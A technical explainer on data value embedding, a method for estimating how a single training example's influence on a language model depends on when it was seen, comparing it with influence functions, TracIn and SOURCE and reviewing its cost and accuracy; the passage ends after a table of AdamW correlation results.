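# Data Value Embedding: measuring how a training example's influence depends on when a language model sees it

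## Why the order of training data changes an example's influence

Data value embedding estimates how much a single training example contributed to the behaviour of a finished language model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and was presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The method belongs to a field called training data attribution, whose estimates matter to people who want to explain a model's output, settle a copyright dispute or pay the suppliers of data. Unusually, data value embedding accounts for timing, so two identical examples can receive different scores if training used them at different moments.

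### How a model learns from a batch

A neural network computes its output using its parameters, a long list of numbers written as one vector $\theta$. The loss $\ell(\theta, z)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on an example $z$. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text, and the loss is high when the model gives low probability to the words that come next. The gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta, z)$ lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss.

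Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model by repeating that step. At step $t$ it takes a small group of examples, the batch $\mathcal{B}_t$, adds up their gradients, and moves the parameters the other way:

$$g_t = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, x), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the summed gradient, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the step size. The run ends after $T$ steps with parameters $\theta_T$.

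An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Small image classifiers often train for many epochs, but large language models often train for only one because their datasets are so big. In a single epoch, each example updates the model once, at one particular $\theta_t$, and every later batch updates the resulting model.

### Leaving one example out

The traditional way to measure an example's contribution is to delete it, train again, and see what happens to the loss on some test example. This is leave-one-out influence:

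$$\mathrm{LOO}(z; z_{\text{test}}) = \ell(\theta_{-z}, z_{\text{test}}) - \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})$$

Here $\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters that training produces without $z$. A positive value means the loss is higher without the example, so the example helped. (Published formulas sometimes flip the sign, and Wang and colleagues use both versions in different parts of their paper. All the formulas below have positive mean helpful.)

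Nobody can afford to do this for a large model, because every example needs its own training run. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics into machine learning. Instead of deleting an example, they change its weight in the training loss by a tiny amount and calculate how far the best parameters move. At the minimum of the training loss the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Reducing the weight of one example upsets the balance, and the distance to the new minimum depends on how sharply the loss curves. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes that curvature. Extending the tiny change to a full removal gives the influence function:

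$$\mathrm{IF}(z; z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, \mathbf{H}^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z), \qquad \mathbf{H} = \sum_{i} \nabla^2 \ell(\theta_T, z_i)$$

The sum runs over the whole training set. Without the inverse Hessian, this would be a dot product that measures whether the training example and the test example push the parameters in the same direction. The inverse Hessian adjusts for the rest of the data, since removing one example changes the parameters less in directions where the other examples constrain them more.

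The derivation assumes that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Under those conditions the order of the data does not matter, because every order leads to the same point. Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple model of this kind, a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits, and the predicted changes closely matched the changes after retraining.

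A neural network's loss has no such bowl shape, and a language model's training run usually stops well before it converges. The formula can still be computed, and Koh and Liang argued that it remains informative when its assumptions fail, though several later studies found it unreliable on deep networks. A more basic problem is that the formula ignores timing, because every term in it comes from the final parameters $\theta_T$. Two identical examples have identical gradients at $\theta_T$, so they get the same score even if training used one near the start and the other near the end. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained on one dataset and then on another. The influence function does not distinguish the two stages, and it assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets, even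 though the second stage may well have undone part of the first.

### Removing an example from one step of one run

Wang and colleagues respond by changing the counterfactual. Suppose training used $z$ at step $s$. Go back to that step, drop $z$ from the batch, and continue the run with the same later batches in the same order and with the same learning rates:

$$\theta'_{s+1} = \theta_s - \eta_s \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}_s \setminus \{z\}} \nabla \ell(\theta_s, x), \qquad \theta'_{k+1} = \theta'_k - \eta_k \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}_k} \nabla \ell(\theta'_k, x) \quad \text{for } k > s$$

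The trajectory-specific leave-one-out influence, or TSLOO, is the resulting change in the final test loss:

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z; z_{\text{test}}) = \ell(\theta'_T, z_{\text{test}}) - \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})$$

The definition includes the step $s$, so an early copy and a late copy of the same text have separate values.

The idea behind TSLOO predates the name. To find harmful training examples in networks that had not converged, *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defined SGD-influence as the difference between the parameters of a run without the example and those of the original run. Multiplying this difference by the test gradient gives an approximate change in loss. SGD-influence drops the example from every step that would have used it, whereas TSLOO drops it from only one step, so the two are the same in a single-epoch run.

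TSLOO measures an example's influence on one trained model. Expected leave-one-out instead averages the change in loss over many possible runs with different random starting parameters and batch orders, so it describes the training procedure. Wang and colleagues associate it with Feldman and Zhang's *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). Wang and colleagues prefer TSLOO because a company that has deployed a particular model, or a supplier whose data went into it, wants to know about that model.

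Researchers disagree about whether attribution should focus on a single training run. Bae and colleagues deliberately average over batch selection because the effect of a removal on any one trajectory "may be noisy and idiosyncratic". Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that attribution should predict how the whole distribution of possible trained models shifts when the data change. In one of their small regression tasks, removing a certain example barely moved the average prediction but made the predictions of retrained models much more scattered, which no score from a single run would reveal. In defence of the single-run approach, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that the randomness of training adds an error to any prediction about a freshly trained model, and no attribution method can remove it. Fixing the starting parameters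 and the data order eliminates this error. They add that averaging accurate single-run answers over many seeds gives the answer for the training procedure as a whole.

That last point seems to settle most of the dispute in principle, though averaging requires a separate training run for each seed. Someone auditing a deployed model needs the influence from the single run that produced it. The average is more useful for choosing data for the next training run, because the data will be shuffled again.

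### Following the change to the end of training

Computing TSLOO exactly would require rerunning the rest of training for each use of each example. Hara and colleagues found an approximation that needs only the original run. It is called unrolling because it follows a small change at one step through all the later steps.

Start at step $s$. The original run subtracted $\eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$ from the parameters on account of $z$, and the altered run did not. Immediately afterwards the two runs therefore differ by

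$$\theta'_{s+1} - \theta_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

which is exact. From then on both runs use the same batches, but they compute the gradients at slightly different parameters. For a small shift, the difference between the two gradients is roughly the Hessian of the batch, $\mathbf{H}_k = \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}_k} \nabla^2 \ell(\theta_k, x)$, times the shift. Each later step therefore does this to the shift, with $\mathbf{I}$ the identity matrix:

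$$\theta'_{k+1} - \theta_{k+1} \approx (\mathbf{I} - \eta_k \mathbf{H}_k)(\theta'_k - \theta_k)$$

Applying this rule at every step from $s+1$ to the last gives the shift in the final parameters. The dot product with the test gradient then converts that shift into a change in test loss:

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z; z_{\text{test}}) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})^{\top} \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (\mathbf{I} - \eta_k \mathbf{H}_k)\right] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

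The factors in the product stand in order of time, with the latest step on the left.

The order of the data affects an example's influence through the product. In directions where the loss curves upward steeply, each factor shrinks the shift, so later training gradually erases the example's contribution. In nearly flat directions, the factor is close to 1 and the contribution persists. The contribution of an early example passes through more of these factors than that of a late one. Its gradient also comes from an earlier model, and may be much larger or point in a different direction than it would later in training.

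A model with one parameter shows how order changes an example's influence. The parameter $\theta$ starts at 0, and training uses a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per batch. Example A has loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, which moves $\theta$ towards 1, and example B has loss $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which moves it towards 0. Training uses A once, then B nine times, then an identical copy of A, and ends at about $\theta = 0.135$. Both losses have curvature 1, so each later step multiplies a shift in $\theta$ by 0.9. Removing the first A initially shifts $\theta$ by 0.1, but the ten later steps shrink this to 0.035. Removing the last A shifts $\theta$ by 0.096, and this shift doesn't shrink because training ends there.

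| Measured on a test example identical to A | First copy of A | Last copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolled estimate | 0.030 | 0.083 |
| TSLOO from actually rerunning | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Influence function | 0.068 | 0.068 |

The late copy of A has nearly three times the value of the early one because nine examples that move the model in the opposite direction come after the early copy. Position alone would not cause this difference. If all eleven examples were copies of A, dropping any one of them would leave the same ten steps, so every copy would have the same value.

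In this toy model the curvature never changes, so the formula gives the exact shift in the parameter, and the small errors in the table come only from converting that shift into a change in loss. In a neural network the Hessian changes as the parameters move, so the approximation can introduce error at every step. The formula also describes SGD, while developers train most language models with AdamW. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) identify this mismatch as a major source of error in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*.

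### When the influence function gives the same answer

The unrolled estimate and the influence function look like quite different objects, but Wang and colleagues connect them in a result they number Theorem 5. They fix a sequence of batches that does not contain $z$, insert $z$ into one of the $T$ batches at random, and average the unrolled estimate over all the positions. Then they make three simplifications. They replace the parameters at every step with the final $\theta_T$, every batch Hessian with the average $\bar{\mathbf{H}} = \mathbf{H}/T$, and every learning rate with a constant $\eta$. The average becomes

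$$\frac{\eta}{T}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})^{\top} \left[\sum_{j=0}^{T-1} (\mathbf{I} - \eta \bar{\mathbf{H}})^{j}\right] \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z)$$

The bracket contains a geometric series. If the curvature is positive in every direction, the learning rate is small and the run is long, the series approaches $(\eta \bar{\mathbf{H}})^{-1}$. The learning rate then cancels and, because $T\bar{\mathbf{H}} = \mathbf{H}$, the expression reduces to the influence function.

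On this reading, the influence function averages an example's effect over every position in training where the example might have appeared, assuming the model never changes. In real training, the model changes a great deal and the learning rate rises and falls on a schedule, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the influence function is an inadequate approximation of even the expected effect of removing an example.

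That conclusion goes slightly beyond the theorem, which gives conditions under which the two agree but does not rule out agreement under others. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that if SGD settles into a local minimum with suitably shrinking learning rates, the unrolled estimate of the parameter change converges to the influence function's estimate, apart from a component in flat directions, even if the loss is not convex. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two sets of predictions reached about 90% late in training. The influence function is therefore better justified than Theorem 5 suggests for models that train for a long time on data they revisit. A language model that sees its data once and stops before converging meets neither the theorem's conditions nor those of Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

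### Earlier methods that use the training path

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, which also looks beyond the final model. TracIn adds up the learning rate times the dot product of the training and test gradients over all the steps that used an example. This measures how much the test loss fell at those steps, but ignores how later training changed that gain. The practical version evaluates every example at each of a few saved checkpoints, so it loses the order of the data. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement because the order would differ in another run. They also object to leave-one-out measures because deleting one of several copies of an example may change almost nothing, even though the copies together matter a lot. This objection also applies to TSLOO.

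SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, is closer to unrolling. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and Hessians as statistically steady within each one. With a single segment, it roughly reduces to the influence function. SOURCE distinguishes early stages of training from late ones, but it averages over positions inside a segment. Bae and colleagues accepted that loss of detail because the exact calculation takes so many resources. Hara and colleagues' algorithm saves the parameters at every step and then retraces the run backwards for each test gradient, and Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Data value embedding keeps the individual steps and avoids the repeated retracing by storing, for each use of an example, the part of the unrolled formula that does not depend on the test example.

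## How data value embeddings are computed for a language model

Apart from the test gradient, everything in the unrolled estimate depends on the training run alone and needs calculating only once. Wang and colleagues call this part the data value embedding of $z$ at step $s$:

$$\mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s)}(z) = \eta_s \left[\prod_{k=s+1}^{T-1} (\mathbf{I} - \eta_k \mathbf{H}_k)\right] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

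The embedding has one entry for each parameter of the model. It estimates how far, and in which direction, the final parameters would move if step $s$ had left out $z$. Its dot product with the test gradient is the estimate of TSLOO:

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z; z_{\text{test}}) \approx \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, \mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s)}(z)$$

Once the embeddings are on disk, estimating the training examples' influence on a new test example takes one gradient calculation plus one dot product per stored embedding, and the test examples can be chosen after training. In-Run Data Shapley, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, also divides credit among examples within a single training run, but it requires the test data from the start. An example used in three epochs has three embeddings, and their sum estimates the effect of removing all three uses.

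### Working backwards from the last step

The definition still contains a Hessian for every step, and a Hessian has as many entries as the square of the number of parameters. Wang and colleagues replace each one with a sum of outer products of gradients (an outer product multiplies a column vector by a row vector to give a matrix):

$$\mathbf{H}_k \approx \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}_k} g_{k,x}\, g_{k,x}^{\top}, \qquad g_{k,x} = \nabla \ell(\theta_k, x)$$

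The justification comes from the loss that language models use. If the model gives probability $f$ to the correct next word, the loss is $-\log f$, and differentiating it twice gives

$$\nabla^2 \ell = \nabla \ell\, \nabla \ell^{\top} - \frac{1}{f} \nabla^2 f$$

Dropping the last term leaves the outer product. Wang and colleagues call this replacement the generalized Gauss-Newton approximation. It is reasonable where $f$ changes almost linearly with the parameters, but it adds its own error, which the next section examines.

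With this replacement, the embeddings of late examples can be used to calculate those of earlier ones. The factor for step $s+1$ acts on the gradient of $z$ first:

$$(\mathbf{I} - \eta_{s+1} \mathbf{H}_{s+1})\, g_{s,z} \approx g_{s,z} - \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}_{s+1}} \left(g_{s+1,x}^{\top}\, g_{s,z}\right) \eta_{s+1}\, g_{s+1,x}$$

The factors for all the later steps then act on both terms. When they act on $\eta_{s+1}\, g_{s+1,x}$, the result is exactly the embedding of $x$ at step $s+1$. Doing the same for every later step gives Wang and colleagues' Theorem 2:

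$$\mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s)}(z) = \eta_s\, g_{s,z} - \eta_s \sum_{k=s+1}^{T-1} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{B}_k} \left(g_{k,x}^{\top}\, g_{s,z}\right) \mathrm{DVEmb}^{(k)}(x)$$

An example's embedding is its own gradient minus a weighted sum of the embeddings of all later training examples, with the whole difference multiplied by the learning rate. The weights are dot products between gradients, and the formula contains no Hessian.

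Evaluating the sum afresh for every example would mean going through the rest of the run each time. Algorithm 1 avoids this by keeping a running matrix $\mathbf{M}$, which starts at zero at the last step. At each step, going backwards, the algorithm calculates the embeddings for that batch and then adds them to the matrix:

$$\mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s)}(z) = \eta_s \left(\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{M}^{(s)}\right) g_{s,z}, \qquad \mathbf{M}^{(s-1)} = \mathbf{M}^{(s)} + \sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}_s} \mathrm{DVEmb}^{(s)}(z)\, g_{s,z}^{\top}$$

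The first formula and the definition of the embedding together imply that $\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{M}^{(s)}$ is the product of all the factors after step $s$. The matrix $\mathbf{M}^{(s)}$ therefore gives the fraction of a shift in each direction that later training removes.

Take a model with two parameters, a learning rate of 0.5, and three training steps with one example each. The gradients are $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The algorithm starts with the third example:

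| Step | Gradient | Diagonal of $\mathbf{M}$ (other entries are 0) | Embedding | Score for test gradient $(1,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $(0,1)$ | 0, 0 | $(0, 0.5)$ | 0 |
| 2 | $(1,0)$ | 0, 0.5 | $(0.5, 0)$ | 0.5 |
| 1 | $(1,0)$ | 0.5, 0.5 | $(0.25, 0)$ | 0.25 |

The first two examples have identical gradients, but the first scores half as much as the second because the second came later and updated the model in the same direction. If the middle gradient is $(0,1)$ instead, no update after step 1 changes the first parameter, and the first example scores 0.5.

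Later training data therefore reduces the influence of similar earlier data. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early training text about quantum computing. The text has less influence on the final model if many more on the subject follow than if it remains one of only a few, because the model could have learned the same things from the later texts.

"Similar" here includes opposite gradients, because the erosion depends on the outer product, which is the same for a gradient and its negative. A middle gradient of $(-1,0)$ would also have cut the first example's score to 0.25. This is why nine examples that pulled the other way could erode the value of the first copy of A in the previous section's one-parameter model. When that model trained only on copies of A, every copy had the same value, unlike the examples in the table above, because its gradients shrank as it learned. The earlier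 copies had larger gradients, which exactly offset the erosion.

### Getting a gradient for every example

Algorithm 1 cannot feasibly be run as written on a real language model. In a model with 410 million parameters, each use of a training example produces a gradient of 410 million numbers, and $\mathbf{M}$ would have about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ entries. The individual gradients are also hard to obtain, because ordinary training calculates only their sum over the batch, using a backward pass that works through the network from output to input. A separate backward pass for every example would multiply the computation by the batch size.

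Wang and colleagues avoid the extra passes by using quantities that the ordinary pass already produces. Much of a language model consists of linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a matrix of weights to get an output vector. The gradient of one example's loss with respect to those weights is the outer product of the example's input to the layer and the derivative of its loss with respect to the layer's output. The backward pass on the summed loss gives this derivative for each example separately, because each example's output from the layer affects only its own loss. Saving these two vectors is therefore enough to reconstruct the example's gradient.

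Storing the pair of vectors instead of the gradient also saves space if the text is short enough. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the gradient has about a million entries and a pair has 2,048. But a language model passes every token (a word or piece of a word) through the layer, and each token adds another pair. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) calculate in *dattri-LLM* that with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, the pairs take less space than the gradient only if the text has fewer than $N_i N_o / (N_i + N_o)$ tokens, which is 512 for this layer. Wang and colleagues trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so storing the pairs for a layer of this size would have saved computation but no space.

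Random projection reduces the gradient's size. One random matrix shortens the layer's input vectors and another shortens the output derivatives. The outer product of the two shortened vectors equals a projection of the full gradient, so the full gradient never has to be built. In their language-model experiments, Wang and colleagues kept 1,024 numbers per layer for each example, roughly a thousandth of the gradient in the layer described above.

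Algorithm 1 then runs entirely on the shortened gradients. Deng and colleagues explain that this works because the recursion is linear in the gradients of individual examples, and random projection approximately preserves the dot products that the recursion uses. Every gradient, including the test gradient at the end, has to be projected with the same random matrices, or the dot products would be meaningless.

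### Splitting the work by layer and by time

If projection shortens each layer's gradient to 1,024 numbers, a single matrix $\mathbf{M}$ covering 100 layers would still have about 10 billion entries. Wang and colleagues run the recursion separately for each layer. This would take 100 matrices of about a million entries each, reducing both the total number of entries and the arithmetic a hundredfold.

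Treating the layers independently ignores part of the curvature. In the full recursion, changing one layer's weights also changes the gradients in the other layers, and giving each layer its own $\mathbf{M}$ leaves out those effects. Wang and colleagues justify the simplification by arguing that interactions within a layer tend to dominate in practice. Researchers who compute influence functions for large models commonly make the same assumption.

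The recursion also has to process the training steps in sequence, which is slow for a long run. Influence checkpointing divides the run into $K$ segments and processes them in parallel. Each segment's recursion starts with $\mathbf{M} = 0$ at the end of that segment, so the resulting embeddings describe influence on the model at that point rather than on the final model. To convert them to influence on the final model, the algorithm also records the product of the factors $(\mathbf{I} - \eta_k \mathbf{H}_k)$ over each segment and multiplies each embedding by the products from all later segments.

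For example, suppose the three-step run with gradients $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,1)$ is split into two segments after step 2. The recursion over the first segment gives the second example an embedding of $(0, 0.5)$. The last segment contains only step 3, whose factor halves any shift in the second parameter, so the example's embedding for the final model is $(0, 0.25)$. Running Algorithm 1 over all three steps at once gives the same result.

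Wang and colleagues put the saving at a factor of $K$. The saving is in running time and requires enough hardware to run all the segments at once, because the total amount of arithmetic does not fall.

The intermediate embeddings can be used to measure a training example's influence on the model at earlier points in training. In the example, the second training example had twice as much influence on the model after step 2 as on the final model. In a real run, anyone who saved the model at the segment boundaries can calculate test gradients at those checkpoints and track how the influence of a fixed piece of text changes as training continues. Wang and colleagues used this method to study early and late data in pretraining.

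### What the calculation costs

Wang and colleagues compared the efficiency of their method with that of LoGRA, which Choe and colleagues introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024). Wang and colleagues describe LoGRA as the most efficient implementation of the influence function at the time. Both methods project gradients, treat layers independently and store one vector per training example. Unlike Wang and colleagues' method, LoGRA needs every training example's gradient at the final parameters, so it has to run the whole dataset through the model again after training. This takes about as much computation as another epoch.

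The test used Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, and 1% of the Pile, a large public collection of text. It ran on a single A100 graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

| | LoGRA | Data value embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Disk space for the stored vectors | 170 GB | 171 GB |
| Peak memory while saving gradients during training | not needed | 64.6 GB |
| Peak memory while computing the stored vectors | 63.6 GB | 0.84 GB |
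| Examples per second while computing the stored vectors | 41.6 | 667.52 |

Data value embedding was about 16 times as fast in the last row, but the two speeds cover different amounts of work. LoGRA's figure includes running the language model on each training example to get its gradient. The figure for data value embedding covers only the backward recursion, which uses gradients already computed during training and doesn't run the model, so it needs only 0.84 GB of memory. The speedup therefore depends on saving gradients during training, when memory use peaked at 64.6 GB, slightly above LoGRA's peak.

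Wang and colleagues argue that saving the gradients need not slow training. The processor can keep training while earlier gradients are copied to main memory, a separate process can write them to disk, and the program can collect several steps' worth before each write. This seems plausible, but they do not report training speed with and without saving, and they count the projections as additional arithmetic in their own analysis. Once the vectors are on disk, queries are equally fast with both methods, since each only takes dot products.

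Disk space is likely to be the harder limit to overcome. Storage grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the whole Pile would need about 17 TB at the same settings. Wang and colleagues say they saved gradients only for the linear layers, and kept only 1,024 numbers for each, because of disk space rather than computation.

### Models without saved gradients, and whole datasets

Many people who want to trace a model's behaviour to its training data did not train the model, or trained it without saving gradients. For them, Wang and colleagues suggest a version that needs only checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers routinely save during training, and a record of which examples were used between them. This version treats all the training between one checkpoint and the next as a single update. It computes each example's gradient at the first checkpoint after the example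 was used, then runs the recursion on these gradients instead of the original ones.

This version loses two of the method's advantages. It requires running all the training data through the model again, as LoGRA does. It also treats all the data between two checkpoints as one batch, so identical examples in that interval get identical scores, however far apart they appeared in training. With enough checkpoints, it can still distinguish early data from late data. Wang and colleagues describe this version but report no tests of how well it works.

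A data market or a copyright settlement would probably need values for whole datasets, such as everything from one publisher, more than scores for individual passages. Wang and colleagues propose valuing a dataset by adding up the embeddings of its examples. They see an advantage over adding up expected leave-one-out scores, because the embeddings already reflect how examples interacted during the training run. But they warn that the estimates rely on a first-order approximation, which suits the small change from removing one example and may become less accurate for large groups.

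The error can be large. Suppose all eleven training examples in the previous section's one-parameter model are copies of A. Training moves $\theta$ from 0 to 0.69, so removing all eleven would shift it by 0.69. With the exact curvature, each copy's embedding has size 0.035, and the eleven add up to only 0.38. Each embedding measures the effect of removing one copy while the other ten remain and partly make up for its absence, so the sum doesn't account for removing them all together. Adding up embeddings could undervalue a publisher with similar articles for the same reason.

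### Model size and software

The largest model Wang and colleagues used in their experiments was Pythia-410M, and they also used the older, smaller GPT-2 Small. They state that with enough hardware, such as eight H100 processors, the method is "readily applicable" to models with billions of parameters, but they did not run it at that scale. Deng and colleagues later applied the recursion to Llama 3.2-1B. They fine-tuned it on only 512 examples in batches of eight, for a total of 64 updates, so their experiment shows that the recursion can handle a larger model but gives little evidence about the computing resources it would need for a long pretraining run.

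The dattri-LLM library of Liu and colleagues includes data value embedding as a built-in method, and the older dattri library also lists it as a supported algorithm. The newer library addresses the main practical obstacle, which is getting gradients out of a training run. A user wraps the existing training call in a few lines of code, and the library records each example's gradients during the normal backward pass. It can save them to disk for later use, and it works when training is spread over several processors.

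Liu and colleagues also report speed tests on models with up to 110 billion parameters and a comparison of attribution accuracy on models with up to 7 billion, but neither included data value embedding. The speed tests covered plain dot products between gradients and two versions of the influence function, K-FAC and EK-FAC, none of which follows an example's effect through the later steps of training.

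## How accurate the influence scores are

Researchers can check a TSLOO estimate by retraining the model without the example. Wang and colleagues did this for small image classifiers trained with SGD and found that the estimates agreed well with the retraining results. Agreement was much weaker when Deng and colleagues ran the same kind of check on language models trained with AdamW.

### Tests on small image models

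Wang and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on 10% of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. They chose 100 training images at random and retrained without each one in turn, leaving the batches otherwise unchanged. They dropped the image either from the last epoch only or from every epoch, and in the second case they compared the result with the sum of the image's embeddings. They used full gradients, with no random projection.

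They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and shows how well two rankings match. They report a high correlation for data value embedding in both versions of the test, whether training lasted three epochs or ten. The influence function's correlation was very weak after three epochs and close to zero after ten. On a small convolutional network, a type designed for images, data value embedding's correlation was 0.818 when examples were removed from the last of ten epochs and 0.682 when they were removed from all ten.

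The effect of removing an example from the last epoch is easier to estimate, because the change passes through less than one epoch of updates and the network has already done most of its learning. When the example is removed from every epoch, some of the changes pass through nearly the whole run, and adding up the embeddings ignores how the ten removals affect one another. In a language model's single epoch, the change from removing an early example also passes through nearly the whole run.

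Wang and colleagues also ran two standard benchmarks on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after mislabelling 10% of them. In the first, each method had to find the wrong labels. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one, so guessing gives 0.5. Data value embedding scored 0.667 and the influence function 0.654, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. KNN-Shapley, which values an example by how much it helps a classifier that copies the labels of nearby examples, scored higher than both, at 0.760.

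In the second benchmark, the researchers trained new networks on only the images that scored highest under each method. Data value embedding produced the most accurate network at all four subset sizes. With 20% of the images, its network classified 39.1% of test images correctly, against 35.4% for KNN-Shapley, the second-best method, and 35.0% for a random choice. With 80% of the images, it reached 60.4%, against 58.0% for the influence function. The scores are evidently useful for ranking data, but they could be useful for that without matching the effects of removing single examples.

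Wang and colleagues do not report checking the scores by retraining a language model. They tested random projection on GPT-2 by comparing scores from projections of 256, 1,024 and 2,304 numbers per layer with scores from a projection of 4,096. The rankings changed less than the influence function's did. But every version used the same recursion, replacement for the Hessian and assumption of SGD, so the test could not reveal errors from these. It also could not show how much accuracy the largest projection had lost.

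### The error bound

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. Their Theorem 3 limits the distance between the true shift in the final parameters and the unrolled estimate of it, written here as $\widehat{\Delta}$:

$$\left\| (\theta'_T - \theta_T) - \widehat{\Delta} \right\| \le \tfrac{32}{3}\, G^2 C^3 L\, e^{C\Lambda}$$

$G$ is the largest possible size of a gradient, and $L$ limits how fast the Hessian changes as the parameters move. $\Lambda$ limits the curvature, which the theorem assumes falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. $C$ sets the learning rate, $\eta_t = C/\sqrt{Tt}$. The number of steps $T$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so the error stays bounded as runs get longer.

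But under this schedule, longer runs also have smaller learning rates, so each example matters less. Leaving out an example at step $s$ initially shifts the parameters by at most $CG/\sqrt{Ts}$, and later steps can magnify this shift by at most a factor of about $e^{C\Lambda}$. The effect therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, while the bound stays the same. In a long enough run, a method that scored every example zero would also satisfy the theorem.

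The bound is loose because the proof allows the two runs to diverge as much as if they shared no data. If the proof used the fact that they differ by only one example, the same argument would give an error that falls as $1/T$, while the limit on the effect falls only as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The unrolled estimate may well be accurate under these assumptions, but Theorem 3 as stated does not prove that it is.

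The theorem's assumptions also differ from practice. Wang and colleagues used AdamW in their language-model experiments, raising the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lowering it along a cosine curve. The theorem assumes exact Hessians, so it does not account for the error from replacing them.

### Replacing curvature with gradients

The recursion approximates the Hessian with a sum of gradient outer products, usually called the empirical Fisher. This sum can differ greatly from both the Hessian and the true Gauss-Newton matrix, because its size depends on how wrong the model's current predictions are.

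Squared loss shows the problem. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $\theta$, the input is 1, and the prediction is off by 0.1. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct answer, so the curvature and the Gauss-Newton matrix are both 1 however large the error is. But the gradient is 0.1, and its outer product with itself is only 0.01.

The one-parameter model from the first section is in this position after its first update, when $\theta$ is 0.1 and example B pulls it towards 0. With the true curvature, the first copy of A had an estimated value of 0.030 and the last copy 0.083. The replacement raises the first copy's value to 0.078, so the effect of timing nearly disappears. This happens because the nine B examples have small gradients, which makes the recursion subtract almost nothing from the first copy's influence.

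Replacing the curvature with the squared gradient works somewhat better for the loss that language models use. Suppose a model chooses between two possible next words and gives one of them a probability of 0.99. The curvature, measured with respect to the score that sets this probability, is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. The squared gradient is far too small (0.0001) when the likely word comes next and far too large (about 0.98) when the unlikely word does. But if the model's probabilities are right, the unlikely word comes next 1% of the time, and the average squared gradient is exactly 0.0099.

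A language model training on text for the first time is closer to this ideal than an image classifier that has memorised its training set. The match is likely to be poor at the start of training, when the model's probabilities are still badly wrong, and it can be poor for any single batch.

### Models trained with AdamW

The choice of optimizer introduces another error, which Deng and colleagues measured directly. SGD uses each batch's gradient once. AdamW keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of past gradients and one of their squares:

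$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \left( \lambda\, \theta_t + \frac{\hat{m}_t}{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\hat{v}_t}} \right)$$

The squaring and division apply to each parameter separately. The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero, $\lambda$ slowly shrinks the parameters, and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Compared with SGD, the division gives relatively larger steps to parameters whose gradients are usually small.

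Wang and colleagues trained their language models with AdamW but computed the embeddings with the SGD formula, and reported that this worked well in their experiments. Deng and colleagues, who include the original paper's first author, Jiachen T. Wang, tested this approach in May 2026. They compared the embedding recursion, which they call SGD-influence, with their own correction, AdamW-influence. They continued training GPT-2 on 512 short Wikipedia passages and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on instruction-following examples. For each model, they chose 50 examples at random and retrained without each one in turn.

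| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Correlation, data value embedding | Correlation, AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| GPT-2 | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
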